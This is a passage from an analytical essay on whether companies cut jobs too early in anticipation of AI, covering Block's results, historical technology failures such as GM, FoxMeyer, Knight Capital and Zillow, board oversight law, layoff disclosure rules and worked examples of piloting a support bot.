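| Losses on loans and transactions | $360m | $600m | +$240m |
| Other costs in adjusted income | $1,820m | $1,720m | −$100m |
| Adjusted operating income | $480m | $920m | +$440m |

Block estimates the savings from the February cut at $800 million to $900 million a year, or $200 million to $225 million a quarter. If it was already saving that much in the third quarter, the cut accounts for about half of the $440 million increase in adjusted operating income. Without the cut, adjusted operating income would still have risen by 45% to 51%, instead of nearly doubling.

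Cash App's growth contributed about as much. Its gross profit rose by roughly $440 million, but additional losses on loans and transactions offset more than half of that.

Adjusted income also leaves out some large costs. In the third quarter, Block recorded $435 million of legal, restructuring and other charges. Most of that was for legal disputes, and nothing suggests that the layoffs caused those disputes. The February plan had cost $495 million by the end of September, near the top of Block's forecast range.

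Losses on loans and transactions are a more serious concern. They rose 66%, while lending rose 40%. If they had grown only as fast as lending, they would have been about $90 million lower in the quarter, which is over 40% of the savings from the job cut.

The difference could have ordinary causes. Lenders record expected losses soon after they make a loan, so recorded losses rise early when lending grows quickly. Block was also expanding newer kinds of credit, which may be riskier. Its finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, told Reuters that repayment rates were strong. No direct evidence shows that Block is making worse loans because it has fewer people, but loan losses are one place where such damage would appear.

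### What Block's results show about AI

Even if the cut raised Block's profit, AI may not have done the work of the people who left. Block had 13,000 employees in late 2023, when Dorsey wrote that the company had grown much faster than its business. It then cut about 1,000 jobs in January 2024 and 931 in March 2025. If it was still overstaffed in 2026, it could have made some of the February cut without AI.

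Qué!'s *Jack Dorsey despidos* (2026) reported on December 5 that Dorsey also attributed the cut to a chain of command that slowed down information and to a model with fewer managers. This may be consistent with his original account if AI now does some of the coordinating that managers used to do. But a company can also remove layers of management without new technology, as Amazon said it was doing in 2025.

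Block cut jobs again in November. In *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, the entertainment site Baller Alert summarizes Business Insider's reporting that some employees learned by message on November 4 that their roles were being eliminated. The affected teams included customer operations and risk operations. Block declined to comment, and the number of jobs cut is unknown.

The message referred to "using better tools to handle routine tasks" but did not mention AI by name. If the tools are AI and already handle those tasks, this could be a realized cut and a sign that the February plan is working. The cut also weakens Dorsey's case for making one deep cut instead of several. Employees who stayed because they expected no more cuts now have a reason to look for other jobs.

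Block's decision to cut risk operations is harder to judge from outside. Fewer people with better tools may well be able to spot bad loans and fraud, but Block cut these jobs when its losses were already growing faster than its lending. Losses on its future loans will therefore be a better test of the decision than the savings on salaries.

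## When a mistaken technology bet endangers the whole company

Most mistaken job cuts come nowhere near threatening a company's survival. Klarna and Ford added people to systems that were still useful and carried on, and the company in the earlier example still earned $90 million a year after its customers had left for good. The stronger version of the argument is that some companies do risk their survival by cutting jobs too early.

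A mistake threatens survival when the company runs out of money before it can stop the losses:

$$F + rT > K$$

$F$ is the upfront cost of the change, $r$ is the monthly loss while the new system is failing, $T$ is the number of months until the company can stop the losses, and $K$ is the cash the company has or can borrow.

The company in the example has annual revenue of $1,000 million and, after cutting payroll by $40 million, annual costs of $860 million. Suppose it has $170 million in cash and credit and pays $20 million in severance. AI takes over order processing and loses half of the orders. If other costs stay the same, the company loses $30 million a month and can last five months. It survives if it can bring the old team back in two months, but not if it needs six months to hire and train a new one.

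Five conditions make this outcome more likely:

- **The possible loss is large relative to the company's capital.** A richer company can survive the same mistake for longer.
- **The rollout is fast.** If the company had tried the system on a tenth of its orders first, it would still have earned about $4.5 million a month.
- **There is no fallback.** The losses continue until the company has built a replacement.
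- **Managers ignore warnings.** The losses then start earlier than the repairs do.
- **The company cannot do without the function that fails.** Mistakes in expense claims annoy employees, but mistakes in orders cut off revenue.

Four well-known failures show how these conditions work in practice. All four were technology bets rather than AI-driven job cuts, so they provide little evidence of how often AI endangers a company.

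### General Motors' robots

General Motors (GM) lost $763 million in 1980, only the second losing year in its history. According to Armstrong and Shah's *A Smarter Strategy for Using Robots*, GM's next chief executive, Roger Smith, came back from a visit to a Toyota factory convinced that the company had to automate. In 1982 GM announced plans for a "factory of the future" in Saginaw, Michigan, with 4,000 robots.

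Smith believed robots could "do anything," according to the Tuck School of Business' *GM and the Great Automation Solution*. GM spent $6 billion on new technology and automation in 1983, $9 billion in 1984 and $10 billion in 1985. Tuck puts the whole program at nearly $45 billion, mostly for factory automation. But Helper and Henderson (2014), in *Management Practices, Relational Contracts, and the Decline of General Motors*, give a similar total that includes acquisitions, so the robots probably cost much less.

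One of GM's new plants, Hamtramck in Detroit, opened in 1985 with 260 robots and cost $500 million, according to *GM's Plants*, part of a student project at the University of Texas at Austin. *Results*, another part of the project, describes robots there smashing cars, fitting the wrong equipment and spraying paint everywhere. In November 1986, The Christian Science Monitor's *GM's downshifts big plans for high-tech wonders in its plants* reported that two of GM's newest plants employed more people and were less productive than many of its US competitors' older factories.

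GM had plenty of warning. By 1985, its own reports indicated that four years of heavy spending had not reduced the Japanese cost advantage. In 1986, its finance chief, F. Alan Smith, pointed out that the $34.7 billion GM planned to spend through 1989 could have bought Toyota and Nissan. Tuck found that the board still kept approving the plans, and that GM insiders held as many as 41% of its seats by 1986.

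GM mistakenly believed that its main problem was the cost of labor. Helper and Henderson cite a later estimate that direct labor, including retirees' pensions and health care, made up only 10% of GM's costs, so even a factory with no workers could not have saved more than that.

GM also had better evidence from NUMMI, the joint venture it ran with Toyota from 1984 in a California plant that GM had closed two years before. Almost all the assembly workers had worked at the plant for GM. With relatively simple equipment and Toyota's way of managing people, they reached about the same productivity and quality as Toyota's plants in Japan. GM was slow to understand why. One vice president ordered a manager to photograph every square inch of NUMMI and make a GM plant look the same.

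GM's spending on robots in the 1980s did not come close to bankrupting it, because the company had plenty of cash, spread the spending over years and kept making cars at its older plants. Its market share fell from 48% to 36% while Smith was in charge, but it did not go bankrupt until 2009. The most popular explanation for this decline is the cost of its union contracts. Helper and Henderson put more weight on poor design, low quality and GM's difficulty in building trust with workers and suppliers. The money GM wasted on robots could have gone into better cars, but the robots were at most one of several causes.

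Ford and Chrysler automated more cautiously than GM. The University of Texas at Austin's *Ford's Approach* attributes this to their being close to bankruptcy in the early 1980s, so they may have avoided GM's mistake because they lacked the money to make it.

### FoxMeyer's order processing

FoxMeyer was a Texas drug distributor with annual revenue of $5 billion at its peak. In 1993 it began a $65 million project to replace its mainframe computers with R/3, a system from the German software company SAP that connects orders, stock and accounts. It also installed ambitious automation software in a new warehouse. The company expected to save $40 million to $50 million a year. Its chief information officer, Robert Brown, told Computerworld, "We are betting our company on this." FoxMeyer had failed by the time Markus and Benjamin (1997) quoted him in *Are you gambling on a magic bullet?*

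Costs rose to more than $100 million. According to strategy+business, FoxMeyer's new system could process only 2.4% as many overnight orders as its old systems, and there were errors even in those. In July 1996 the company took a $34 million charge for mix-ups in stock and orders, and in August it filed for bankruptcy protection.

Drug distributors keep very little of their revenue as profit, so a $100 million project was a large expense for FoxMeyer, even with $5 billion in revenue. If FoxMeyer's profit was 1% of revenue, the project cost it two years of profit.

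The software's share of the blame is disputed. The Register's *SAP software "hastened" company's demise* (1998) reported that FoxMeyer's bankruptcy trustee had sued SAP and Andersen Consulting, which installed the system, for $500 million each. The trustee's job was to recover money, so he had good reason to blame two companies that could pay. His claim that the software hastened the collapse also suggests FoxMeyer had other problems. Its major customer, Phar-Mor, had gone bankrupt in May 1993, and the contract that replaced this business forced major changes to the project.

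Markus and Benjamin blamed managers' unrealistic expectations of the technology rather than the technology itself. In *The FoxMeyer Drugs' Bankruptcy*, Scott (1999) analyzed the case partly as escalation, in which managers keep funding a failing project.

FoxMeyer may have had a fallback. If it had lost more than 97% of its overnight orders, it would probably have closed within days, so the old systems must have kept handling most of them for some time. It may have failed because it couldn't afford the new system and its errors while also losing a large customer.

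### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell shares so that others can trade. On August 1, 2012, its software received 212 small customer orders and sent millions of orders into the market over 45 minutes. According to an order by the SEC, the US securities regulator, Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, about 7% of their value.

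Nobody at Knight had knowingly bet the company. The trouble began with a badly installed software update, and Finextra reported that one of the underlying faults dated back to 2005, when Knight had moved a section of code. Knight had made the ordinary assumption that the update would work as intended. The size of a bet depends on how much the company could lose, so a cheap update can put more at risk than a $100 million project.

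Knight could have prevented the loss. The SEC found that an internal system had sent staff 97 emails identifying an error before the market opened. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them that day. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that Knight's risk monitor was not connected to the system that entered orders, so nothing stopped the orders automatically when the firm exceeded its limits. Knight kept sending orders while its technicians looked for the cause.

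The loss pushed Knight "to the edge of bankruptcy," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). A group of investors rescued the firm, which later merged with Getco, another electronic trading firm. The SEC's case was about missing controls, so it doesn't show that Knight should have gone back to human traders. A spending limit that stopped the software automatically would have been enough.

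### Zillow's home buying

The property website Zillow began buying homes in 2018 through Zillow Offers. It used algorithms to estimate what a home would sell for, then bought it, renovated it and tried to resell it at a profit. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 but sold only 3,032, and that it lost about $304 million on the program because it had paid more for homes than it now expected to get back.

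On November 2, 2021, Zillow announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut a quarter of its more than 6,400 employees. "The unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated," its chief executive, Rich Barton, said in a statement from Zillow (2021). Zillow cut the jobs because the bet had failed, not because it hoped an algorithm would do the work.

Zillow's home-buying business had trouble with renovations as well as forecasting. National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021) noted that Zillow had already stopped signing new purchase contracts the month before because of a renovation backlog. The two problems made each other worse, because a home that waits months for repairs has to be priced further ahead. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* reported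 that Zillow found it too hard to predict prices more than six months out and that the business needed too much capital.

Zillow still had about 7,000 homes to sell, for an expected $2.8 billion. If house prices had fallen by 20%, it would have lost another $560 million. A fall like that might have endangered the company if it had kept expanding the business for a few more years. Instead, it was able to get out because Zillow Offers served only a small portion of its customers. Revenue in its main internet business rose 16% that quarter to $480 million, according to TipRanks.

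### Which conditions mattered most

| | General Motors | FoxMeyer | Knight | Zillow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible loss large relative to capital | No, it had plenty of cash | Probably | Yes | Not yet |
| Fast rollout | Faster than staff could learn | No, it took years | Yes, within minutes | Yes |
| Lacked a fallback | No, older plants kept running | Unclear | Yes | No, the website kept earning |
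| Ignored warnings | Yes, for years | Unclear | Yes | No, it stopped buying |
| Essential function | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Outcome | Lost market share, bankrupt in 2009 | Bankrupt in 1996 | Rescued, then merged | Closed the business |

The technology helped to bring down FoxMeyer and Knight. Both companies faced losses that were large for their size, in a function they couldn't do without. GM ignored warnings for years, which made its mistake far more expensive but not fatal. However, four cases are too few to prove that the relative size of the loss and the importance of the function matter most, and these cases are well known only because they went badly.

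An AI-driven job cut usually costs much less up front than a new factory, and it brings in cash once the savings have covered the severance. In that respect it is a safer bet than GM's or FoxMeyer's. But GM still had its older plants when the robots failed. A company that dismisses the people who did a job loses its fallback, and it may also lose the people most likely to notice that something is going wrong.

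The danger depends heavily on which jobs a company cuts. A software company that dismisses too many marketing staff may grow more slowly for a year. A small insurer that dismisses most of its claims handlers could pay thousands of false claims before anyone notices, because an AI system can approve payments much faster than people can check them.

### Whether downsizing makes bankruptcy more likely

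In *Cure or curse*, Zorn, Norman and colleagues (2017) studied whether the upheaval of downsizing, whatever its reason, starts a decline that companies struggle to reverse. In a summary of their research, they wrote that downsizing may increase the likelihood of bankruptcy. Companies lose knowledge when employees leave, and those who remain have too much work and too little time to learn new skills. They also trust management less, which can reduce innovation years later.

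The workload explanation applies to AI-driven cuts only if AI fails to take over the work, but the loss of knowledge and trust could do harm even if AI succeeds.

The main difficulty with such research is that struggling companies cut more jobs. HR Magazine reported that company performance was the most important of six factors that preceded decisions to shrink or expand. Suppose 200 of 1,000 companies are struggling, and 10% of these will go bankrupt within five years, compared with 1% of the healthy ones. If half of the struggling companies and a tenth of the healthy ones cut jobs, about 6% of the companies that cut jobs will go bankrupt, compared with 2.1% of the others. Cutting jobs would appear to almost triple the risk of bankruptcy even if it had no effect.

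Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing companies with similar profits and debts. But managers often know that orders are falling before it shows in the accounts, so some of the difference would remain.

Not every job cut is a sign of distress. *Examining the Incidence of Downsizing and Its Effect on Establishment Performance* distinguishes downsizing meant to improve efficiency from downsizing forced by weak demand. It also reports that an employer's own practices, such as severance pay and profit sharing, were important predictors of later downsizing. The fairest test of AI-driven cuts would include only companies whose sales were growing when they cut jobs, as Block's were. No one has run this test, because too few such cuts are old enough.

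### BuzzFeed and AI-written content

The online publisher BuzzFeed is the closest example of a company whose survival came into doubt after it turned to AI. It closed its news division in April 2023. A month later its chief executive, Jonah Peretti, promised that AI would "replace the majority of static content" on the site, according to Futurism.

In March 2026, BuzzFeed (2026) reported a loss of $57.3 million for the previous year and "substantial doubt" about its ability to stay in business. It had $8.5 million in unrestricted cash and owed $45 million under a single credit agreement. The media owner Byron Allen took control in May. In July the company cut 35% of its workforce (Katz, 2026, *BuzzFeed to Lay Off 35% of Workforce After Byron Allen Takeover*). In November its shares fell 38% in one morning after poor third-quarter results.

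Tangermann (2026), in *BuzzFeed Stock in Free Fall as Pivot to AI Blows Up*, blamed the company's bet on AI. BuzzFeed's accounts give only weak support for this. The company had accumulated losses of $622 million by the end of 2024, and said it had owed more than $180 million three years before its March report. More than half of the loss for 2025 was a write-down that followed the fall in its share price.

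Another explanation is that advertisers were moving to TikTok and Instagram, as Babu (2026) reported in *BuzzFeed flags going concern risk, shares down*. In 2025, BuzzFeed's revenue from automatically placed advertisements rose 7%, while its other advertising revenue fell by about a quarter. This fits Babu's explanation, since the other revenue comes mostly from advertising that brands choose to buy from BuzzFeed. But it would also happen if brands didn't want to appear next to AI-written articles.

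AI also hurts publishers that never use it, because people who get an answer from a search engine's AI have less reason to visit the site it came from. *People Inc. loses 26% of core web sessions* (Rijo, 2026) described this at the owner of People magazine. *Business Insider to cut 25% of staff* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in December that another publisher was shrinking for the same reason. BuzzFeed was probably less exposed, since it said most visits to its main site came directly or from its own pages.

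It is also unclear how many people BuzzFeed replaced with AI. It closed its newsroom before Peretti made his promise, and *BuzzFeed cuts a third of its staff, and AI didn’t save it* (Dina, 2026) describes the July layoffs as an indebted company's attempt to stem its losses. BuzzFeed was already in trouble, so at most AI failed to save it.

No clear case has yet emerged of a company whose survival came into doubt because it replaced staff with AI. That is some evidence against the stronger version of the argument, but most large AI-driven cuts are less than two years old. GM had been spending heavily on automation for four years by the time its own reports showed that it had not narrowed the cost gap with Japanese carmakers. A small company could also fail this way unnoticed.

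### The danger of adopting too late

GM may well have lost more by changing its management too slowly than by buying robots too eagerly. According to Helper and Henderson, the company took more than two decades to adopt Toyota's practices consistently.

A company can't always avoid the risk by leaving things as they are. People Inc. would have lost search traffic whether or not it changed anything, but it has found other sources of income. Rijo reported that its licensing revenue rose 49% to $52.7 million while its digital advertising fell 8%.

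Collections of business failures also make bold decisions look more dangerous than they are. Suppose 200 companies make equally bold bets, and ten go bankrupt while 120 do better than they would have by waiting. A book about the ten would make the bet look reckless, although only 5% of the companies failed. Such a book would leave out Block, which has had strong results since its job cut, and the software company IgniteTech, whose chief executive stands by his layoffs but is not a neutral judge of them.

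But good odds don't always justify a bet. Suppose a company worth $500 million has a 90% chance of gaining $100 million from a bet and a 10% chance of losing everything. The average gain is $40 million, so an investor with shares in fifty such companies would want all of them to try. But a company that took five of these bets in a row would have only a 59% chance of surviving, and its employees, who depend on one company for their jobs, can't spread the risk as the investor can.

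Instead of taking or refusing the whole bet, the company may be able to try the system in one department first. The delay might reduce its gain to $90 million if the system worked, but the company could stop in time if it failed. Its average gain would then be $81 million, about twice the average from betting everything at once.

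## What evidence boards ask for and use

A board can require management to test an AI system in one department before cutting jobs across the company. The argument's sixth premise is that boards seldom ask for this kind of evidence.

### How a proposed cut reaches the board

Directors usually meet only a few times a year, and they learn about proposed job cuts mainly from the executives proposing them. For example, a claims handler may know that the new system misreads handwritten forms. The handler's manager reports that accuracy is 92% and rising, the head of operations puts that figure in a summary, and the finance chief turns it into a savings forecast. The directors never learn that the system misreads handwritten forms, even though nobody has lied.

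Executives also choose which results to show. Take the earlier example, in which AI is equally likely to be ready or not and a pilot is right 70% of the time, so one success raises the chance that AI is ready from 50% to 70%. Now suppose four departments each run a pilot, and the chief executive shows the board one that succeeded. At least one of the four would succeed 99% of the time if AI is ready, but also 76% of the time if it isn't, so the chance that AI is ready is only 57%. Directors who don't know about the other three pilots will still think it is 70%. They can avoid this mistake by asking how many pilots there were and what happened in each.

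Sometimes the board wants to move faster than the chief executive. About 60% of the chief executives BCG surveyed said their boards were rushing AI, and more than a third said their boards overestimated what it can replace. In such companies, the chief executive may be holding back job cuts. But chief executives have an obvious reason to describe themselves as more careful than their boards, and only 24% of the people surveyed came from public companies.

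BCG also suggests that directors who know little about AI feel more urgency because they fear missing out. Its chart on this point appears to cover only the 2% of board members who were unsure about their own knowledge (about five people), so it is very weak evidence.

### The business judgment rule

Most large US public companies are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware's courts largely decide what directors owe shareholders. Under the business judgment rule, the courts presume that directors acted in good faith, informed themselves and had no conflict of interest. Kennedys' *Reinforcing the shield* (2026) explains that the rule generally covers honest mistakes and bad outcomes if the director or officer did not gain personally.

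In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), directors lost this protection because they had not informed themselves. Jerome Van Gorkom, who ran the railcar company Trans Union, had arranged to sell it for $55 a share when the shares traded at about $38. The board approved the sale at a two-hour meeting, after Van Gorkom spoke for 20 minutes. The directors had no written study of the company's value and had not read the merger agreement. The Delaware Supreme Court found them grossly negligent, and the case settled for $23.5 million.

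A board that approves thousands of job cuts after a short talk by the chief executive could look much like Trans Union's. But in 1986 Delaware changed its law to let companies put a clause in their charters that frees directors from paying damages for breaching the duty of care, which includes the duty to be informed. Such clauses are routine, according to The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026), but they don't cover breaches of the duty of loyalty, such as acting in bad faith. Directors who behaved as Trans Union's did would therefore probably pay no damages today.

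A board must approve the sale of the company, but it often doesn't have to approve a layoff. If the directors never voted on a layoff, shareholders can't claim that the directors voted without enough information. They would have to argue that the board failed to oversee the company.

### The duty to monitor

Directors' duty of oversight comes from a 1996 Delaware decision about the health care company Caremark. They must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that reports important risks to them, and then monitor it. In 2006 the Delaware Supreme Court made this duty part of the duty of loyalty, so a charter clause can't excuse a breach of it. But shareholders have to show bad faith, and the judge in the Caremark case called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" (quoted in *Duty of Oversight*, 2026).

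Some claims have succeeded. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let a case go ahead against the directors of an ice cream maker whose board had no system for monitoring food safety. A suit over safety at Boeing ended in 2021 with one of the largest settlements of its kind.

A second Boeing suit shows how much freedom boards still have in responding to warnings. After a door plug blew out of a Boeing plane in January 2024, shareholders alleged that directors had ignored dozens of warnings. The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the case on August 13, 2026 (Skadden, *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, 2026). The court reasoned that once a board has a working reporting system and monitors it, the board's response to the information is a business judgment (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential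 Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*).

Suppose the company in the earlier example cuts its payroll by $40 million, permanently loses $50 million of profit a year, and its shareholders sue the directors. A court would consider, roughly in this order:

1. **Did most of the directors have a conflict?** Probably not. The chief executive's bonus may depend on the cut, but outside directors don't share in it.
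2. **Were they grossly negligent in informing themselves?** Possibly, if they approved the cut after a vendor's demonstration and a few slides.
3. **Does the charter protect them from damages anyway?** Usually it does.
4. **Did they act in bad faith?** Shareholders would need evidence that the directors had no reporting system at all, or knew of serious warnings and deliberately ignored them.

A claim over a bad AI bet would rarely get past the last two steps. Three lawyers at Akerman write in *Operational AI Washing* (Coleman, King and Janvier, 2026) that Delaware law does not impose liability for flawed technology or failed investments. As of June 2026, they knew of no final Delaware decision that applied the duty to monitor to AI. In November, shareholders accused Alphabet's board of ignoring red flags about AI, but their suit alleges that the company broke copyright and biometric privacy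 law, according to Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*. A suit over an honest mistake about how many support staff a chatbot can replace would be much weaker.

This leniency has a good justification, because an outside director who earns $300,000 a year cannot cover a $200 million loss. Directors held responsible for such losses would refuse many worthwhile risks, and fear of lawsuits might lead them to reject AI that works.

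### What record would protect directors

Delaware shareholders can ask to inspect a company's records, and often do so before suing. Coleman and colleagues compare two kinds of board minutes. The first kind records only that the technology chief gave an update on AI and that the board took no action. They say such minutes offer no protection. The second kind records that directors asked about a backlog in checking the company's underwriting models, requested written answers within 30 days and scheduled a follow-up.

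For an AI-driven job cut, useful records would include the tasks AI is meant to take over, the results of every test, who checked them, and what management expects to happen if the system fails. The lawyers also recommend giving whoever is responsible for AI direct access to a board committee, so that they can raise a warning without going through the chief executive.

However, courts look at how directors decided, not at how good the evidence was. A board that asked sensible questions and recorded overoptimistic answers could be well protected. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives directors a strong reason to keep better minutes but only a weak one to demand a controlled trial.

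### Lawsuits over what companies say about AI

Companies face more legal risk from describing a job cut misleadingly than from making a bad one. In the first article of *Operational AI Washing*, King, Coleman and Janvier (2026) describe how a case over a misleading description could work. A company doesn't have to tell investors about every financial difficulty. But if it attributes layoffs to AI and omits that it was running short of cash, investors could argue that it told a half-truth.

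They would also have to show intent to deceive, or at least recklessness. King and colleagues expect them to look for low spending on AI, share sales by executives around the time of the layoffs, and board minutes that never mention the technology.

No federal court had issued a decisive ruling on this theory by May 2026. Shareholders sued Klarna, which looks like an obvious target for such a claim, in December 2025, but they alleged that it had understated its likely credit losses.

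Regulators have mostly acted on false claims about products. In January 2025, the restaurant technology company Presto settled SEC charges that it had falsely claimed its AI eliminated human order-taking, when people abroad processed most of the orders. In April, prosecutors charged the founder of the shopping app Nate with falsely claiming that AI completed purchases, when contractors made them by hand. These cases concern whether AI did the work the companies said it did, which is easier to prove than why a company laid people off.

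US securities law also gives some protection to forecasts, so a company is safer saying that it expects AI to do the work than saying that AI already does it. This rewards companies for being honest about cutting jobs before AI can do the work, but does little to discourage those cuts.

Twenty-six Meta employees sued the company in July 2026, alleging that it had used AI to help choose whom to lay off and had penalized people on medical or family leave (Ortutay and Olson, 2026, *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers*). Meta said that people made the decisions. A ruling for the employees would not settle whether AI could do their work.

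Shareholders can also ask for information through proposals at annual meetings. In 2024 the labor federation AFL-CIO asked Apple to report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines. The proposal failed but won more than a third of the vote. Shareholders could use a similar proposal to ask how a company tested AI before cutting jobs, though such votes are usually advisory.

### Disclosure rules for AI-related layoffs

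Under the federal WARN Act, large US employers must give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs but don't have to report a reason, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY*. Several states have begun to ask employers for a reason.

In 2025, New York added a checkbox to its layoff notices for employers to indicate whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the cuts. An employer that ticks it must name the technology. National Law Review noted that no employer reported AI in the first year. Employers nationwide attributed more than 50,000 announced job cuts to AI in 2025, so AI probably played a part in some of New York's. Some cuts may have been too small to require a notice, and some employers may have credited AI when speaking to investors but left the box empty.

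California's new law, signed on September 30, 2026, requires employers to disclose more. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), it applies to mass layoffs, relocations and closures caused "in whole or in substantial part" by AI or other automation replacing jobs. The employer must list how many layoffs are due to the technology, in which occupations and places, which job functions the technology will take over, and what type of system it is. The state will publish a summary every quarter. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that the law takes effect in July 2027, although the text sets no starting date.

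California doesn't require proof that the AI system works, so a company can comply while cutting jobs in anticipation of what AI will do. But the company will have to list the functions AI is to take over, and a board could ask to see that list before approving the cuts. An employer that doesn't want to make the list has a reason to attribute the cuts to something other than AI.

In October 2026, Connecticut began requiring employers to state in their layoff notices whether the layoffs are related to AI. New York's legislature has gone further and passed a bill requiring companies to report annually on AI's effects on their workforces, with fines of up to $500 a day for late reports, according to Thompson Coburn's *New York Legislature Passes AI Workforce Impact Disclosure Bill*. The governor had not signed the bill as of the end of August. A bipartisan Senate bill would require companies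 to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. These rules would give the public better data, but most of it would arrive after the board had made its decision.

### Works councils in Europe

EU law requires employers planning collective redundancies to consult employee representatives and give them the reasons in writing, so European employees often get to question job cuts before they happen. TNW reported that a revised EU directive will add financial penalties for companies that fail to consult before making such decisions.

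Germany gives employees more influence than most countries do. Employees can elect a works council to represent them within the company. In companies with more than 20 employees, management has to negotiate with the council about large job cuts, and the council can bring in an outside expert on AI at the company's expense. The council generally can't veto the cuts, but it can delay them and obtain compensation for the people affected. At the largest German companies, employees also elect half of the supervisory board, so directors don't depend entirely on executives for information.

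A works council may point out problems that management has overlooked, as the union did at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. Its members also want to protect jobs, so they may play down what AI can do. Directors who hear from both sides are likely to learn more than those who hear only from management. The main drawback is that consultation takes time, and the delay is expensive if the AI is ready.

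### What boards do about AI

For its *2025 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2025), the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), a US membership body, asked directors of public companies what their boards had done about AI. More than 62% said their boards set aside time for it at full board meetings. The detailed table, based on 146 responses, shows that far fewer had taken steps that would help them judge whether AI works.

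| What the board had done | Share |
|---|---|
| Assessed risks associated with AI | 49% |
| Adopted an AI governance framework | 36% |
| Checked where the company uses AI | 23% |
| Set up AI education for directors | 18% |
| Set metrics for management's reports | 6% |

The last row represents nine boards and is the best available evidence for the premise, because a board that hasn't said what it wants measured will probably get whatever management chooses to measure. But the survey is more than a year old, and a board could still have demanded a trial before a particular job cut.

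Directors seem to know they need more AI expertise. PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* reports that 71% say AI is the board capability most in need of strengthening. In BCG's survey, 75% of board members rated their knowledge of AI as equal to or better than that of their peers, though a director can know as much as other directors and still not know enough.

How often boards discuss AI may also matter. Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* (2026) found that companies whose boards discussed AI regularly had significantly higher returns from it. The discussions may have helped, or boards may talk more about AI when the results are good.

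Less is known about whether boards plan for failure. In a survey reported in Corporate Board Member's *How Boards Are Rethinking Risk, Data And AI*, 84% of more than 200 directors said their boards had changed how they plan for different scenarios over the past five years. Those scenarios include economic shocks and many other risks, so the figure is weak evidence that boards plan for an AI system failing. Allwork.Space reported that in Writer's survey of executives, more than a third said they had no formal governance plan for AI agents, and a similar share weren't confident that they could quickly shut down a system that caused harm. If those answers are accurate, some boards oversee systems that management can't reliably turn off.

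None of these surveys asked directors whether they demand proof before a job cut, so the premise is plausible but has only indirect support.

### Which evidence deserves the most weight

The table ranks the evidence a board might see, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it shows | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor demonstration | The system can handle examples the vendor chose | Vendors seldom demonstrate failures |
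| Another firm's announcement | That firm made a cut and credited AI | It may have had other reasons, and the results aren't in yet |
| Internal usage figures | Employees use the tool | Using it often doesn't mean getting more done |
| Pilot | Work went better or worse while the company used the system | Something else may have changed at the same time |
| Pilot with a comparison group | How much difference the system made | The groups may differ or be too small |

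Another firm's experience deserves more weight once that firm has published results, especially if it does similar work. Usage figures are weaker evidence if employees know management is watching those figures. *Human Resources Director* reported that Amazon employees had gamed an internal leaderboard of AI use. Elena Magrini, the Lightcast economist, recommends that companies first define the problem they want to solve, then set measures of success and test AI against the way they work now.

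To see why the comparison matters, suppose a company gives one support office an AI assistant in January. The average time per case falls from 10 minutes to 7.5, which suggests that 75 people could do the work of 100. But the time also falls from 10 minutes to 9 in a similar office without the assistant, because customers ask simpler questions in January. The assistant therefore saved about 1.5 minutes per case, and the company will need 85 people once the harder questions return.

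### A support bot that closes 70% of chats

Even a pilot inside the company can mislead if it measures the wrong thing. Suppose a company receives 10,000 support chats a week, and each takes an agent 24 minutes on average. An agent who works 40 hours a week can handle 100 chats, so the company employs 100 agents.

The company tries a support bot, which closes 7,000 of the chats. The executive in charge tells the board that the bot handles 70% of the work and proposes to keep 30 agents.

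But the bot can close a chat without solving the customer's problem. Of the 7,000 customers, 1,500 contact the company again within a week because the answer didn't help. In another 1,000 chats, the bot only opened a ticket for a human agent. That leaves 4,500 chats that the bot resolved, or 45% of the total, and 5,500 that still need a person.

Those 5,500 chats are also harder than average. If the chats the bot resolved would have taken an agent only 16 minutes each, the bot saves 72,000 of the 240,000 minutes agents used to spend on chats. The remaining 168,000 minutes require 70 agents.

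| How the company counts | Chats left for agents | Agents needed |
|---|---|---|
| No bot | 10,000 | 100 |
| Every closed chat counts as resolved | 3,000 | 30 |
| Repeat contacts and escalations count as unresolved | 5,500 | 55 |
| The remaining chats also take longer | 5,500 | 70 |

The bot does the work of 30 people, so it is still useful. But a company that followed the original proposal would dismiss 70 people and be left with less than half the staff it needs.

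Even 45% could be too high, since some customers give up without contacting the company again. To check, the company could ask experienced agents to read a random sample of closed chats. With a sample of 400, the estimated share of chats that were truly resolved would usually be within about five percentage points of the actual share. The company should check a sample of chats handled by human agents in the same way, because people also give answers that don't help.

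### Staged cuts and a plan for reversal

The board could approve the 30 job cuts in three stages of ten. Each stage would go ahead only if, over the previous eight weeks, the bot had truly resolved at least 45% of chats and customers had waited no longer than before. The company would stop cutting and start rehiring if the resolution rate stayed below 40% for a month.

Setting these thresholds before the first cut is important because an executive who has already announced savings will be tempted to treat a rate of 38% as close enough. The thresholds also have to relate to staffing. In this example, each percentage point replaces about two thirds of an agent, so a fall from 45% to 40% after all 30 agents have left would leave the company about three short, which it could probably cover with overtime. A fall to 30% would leave it ten short.

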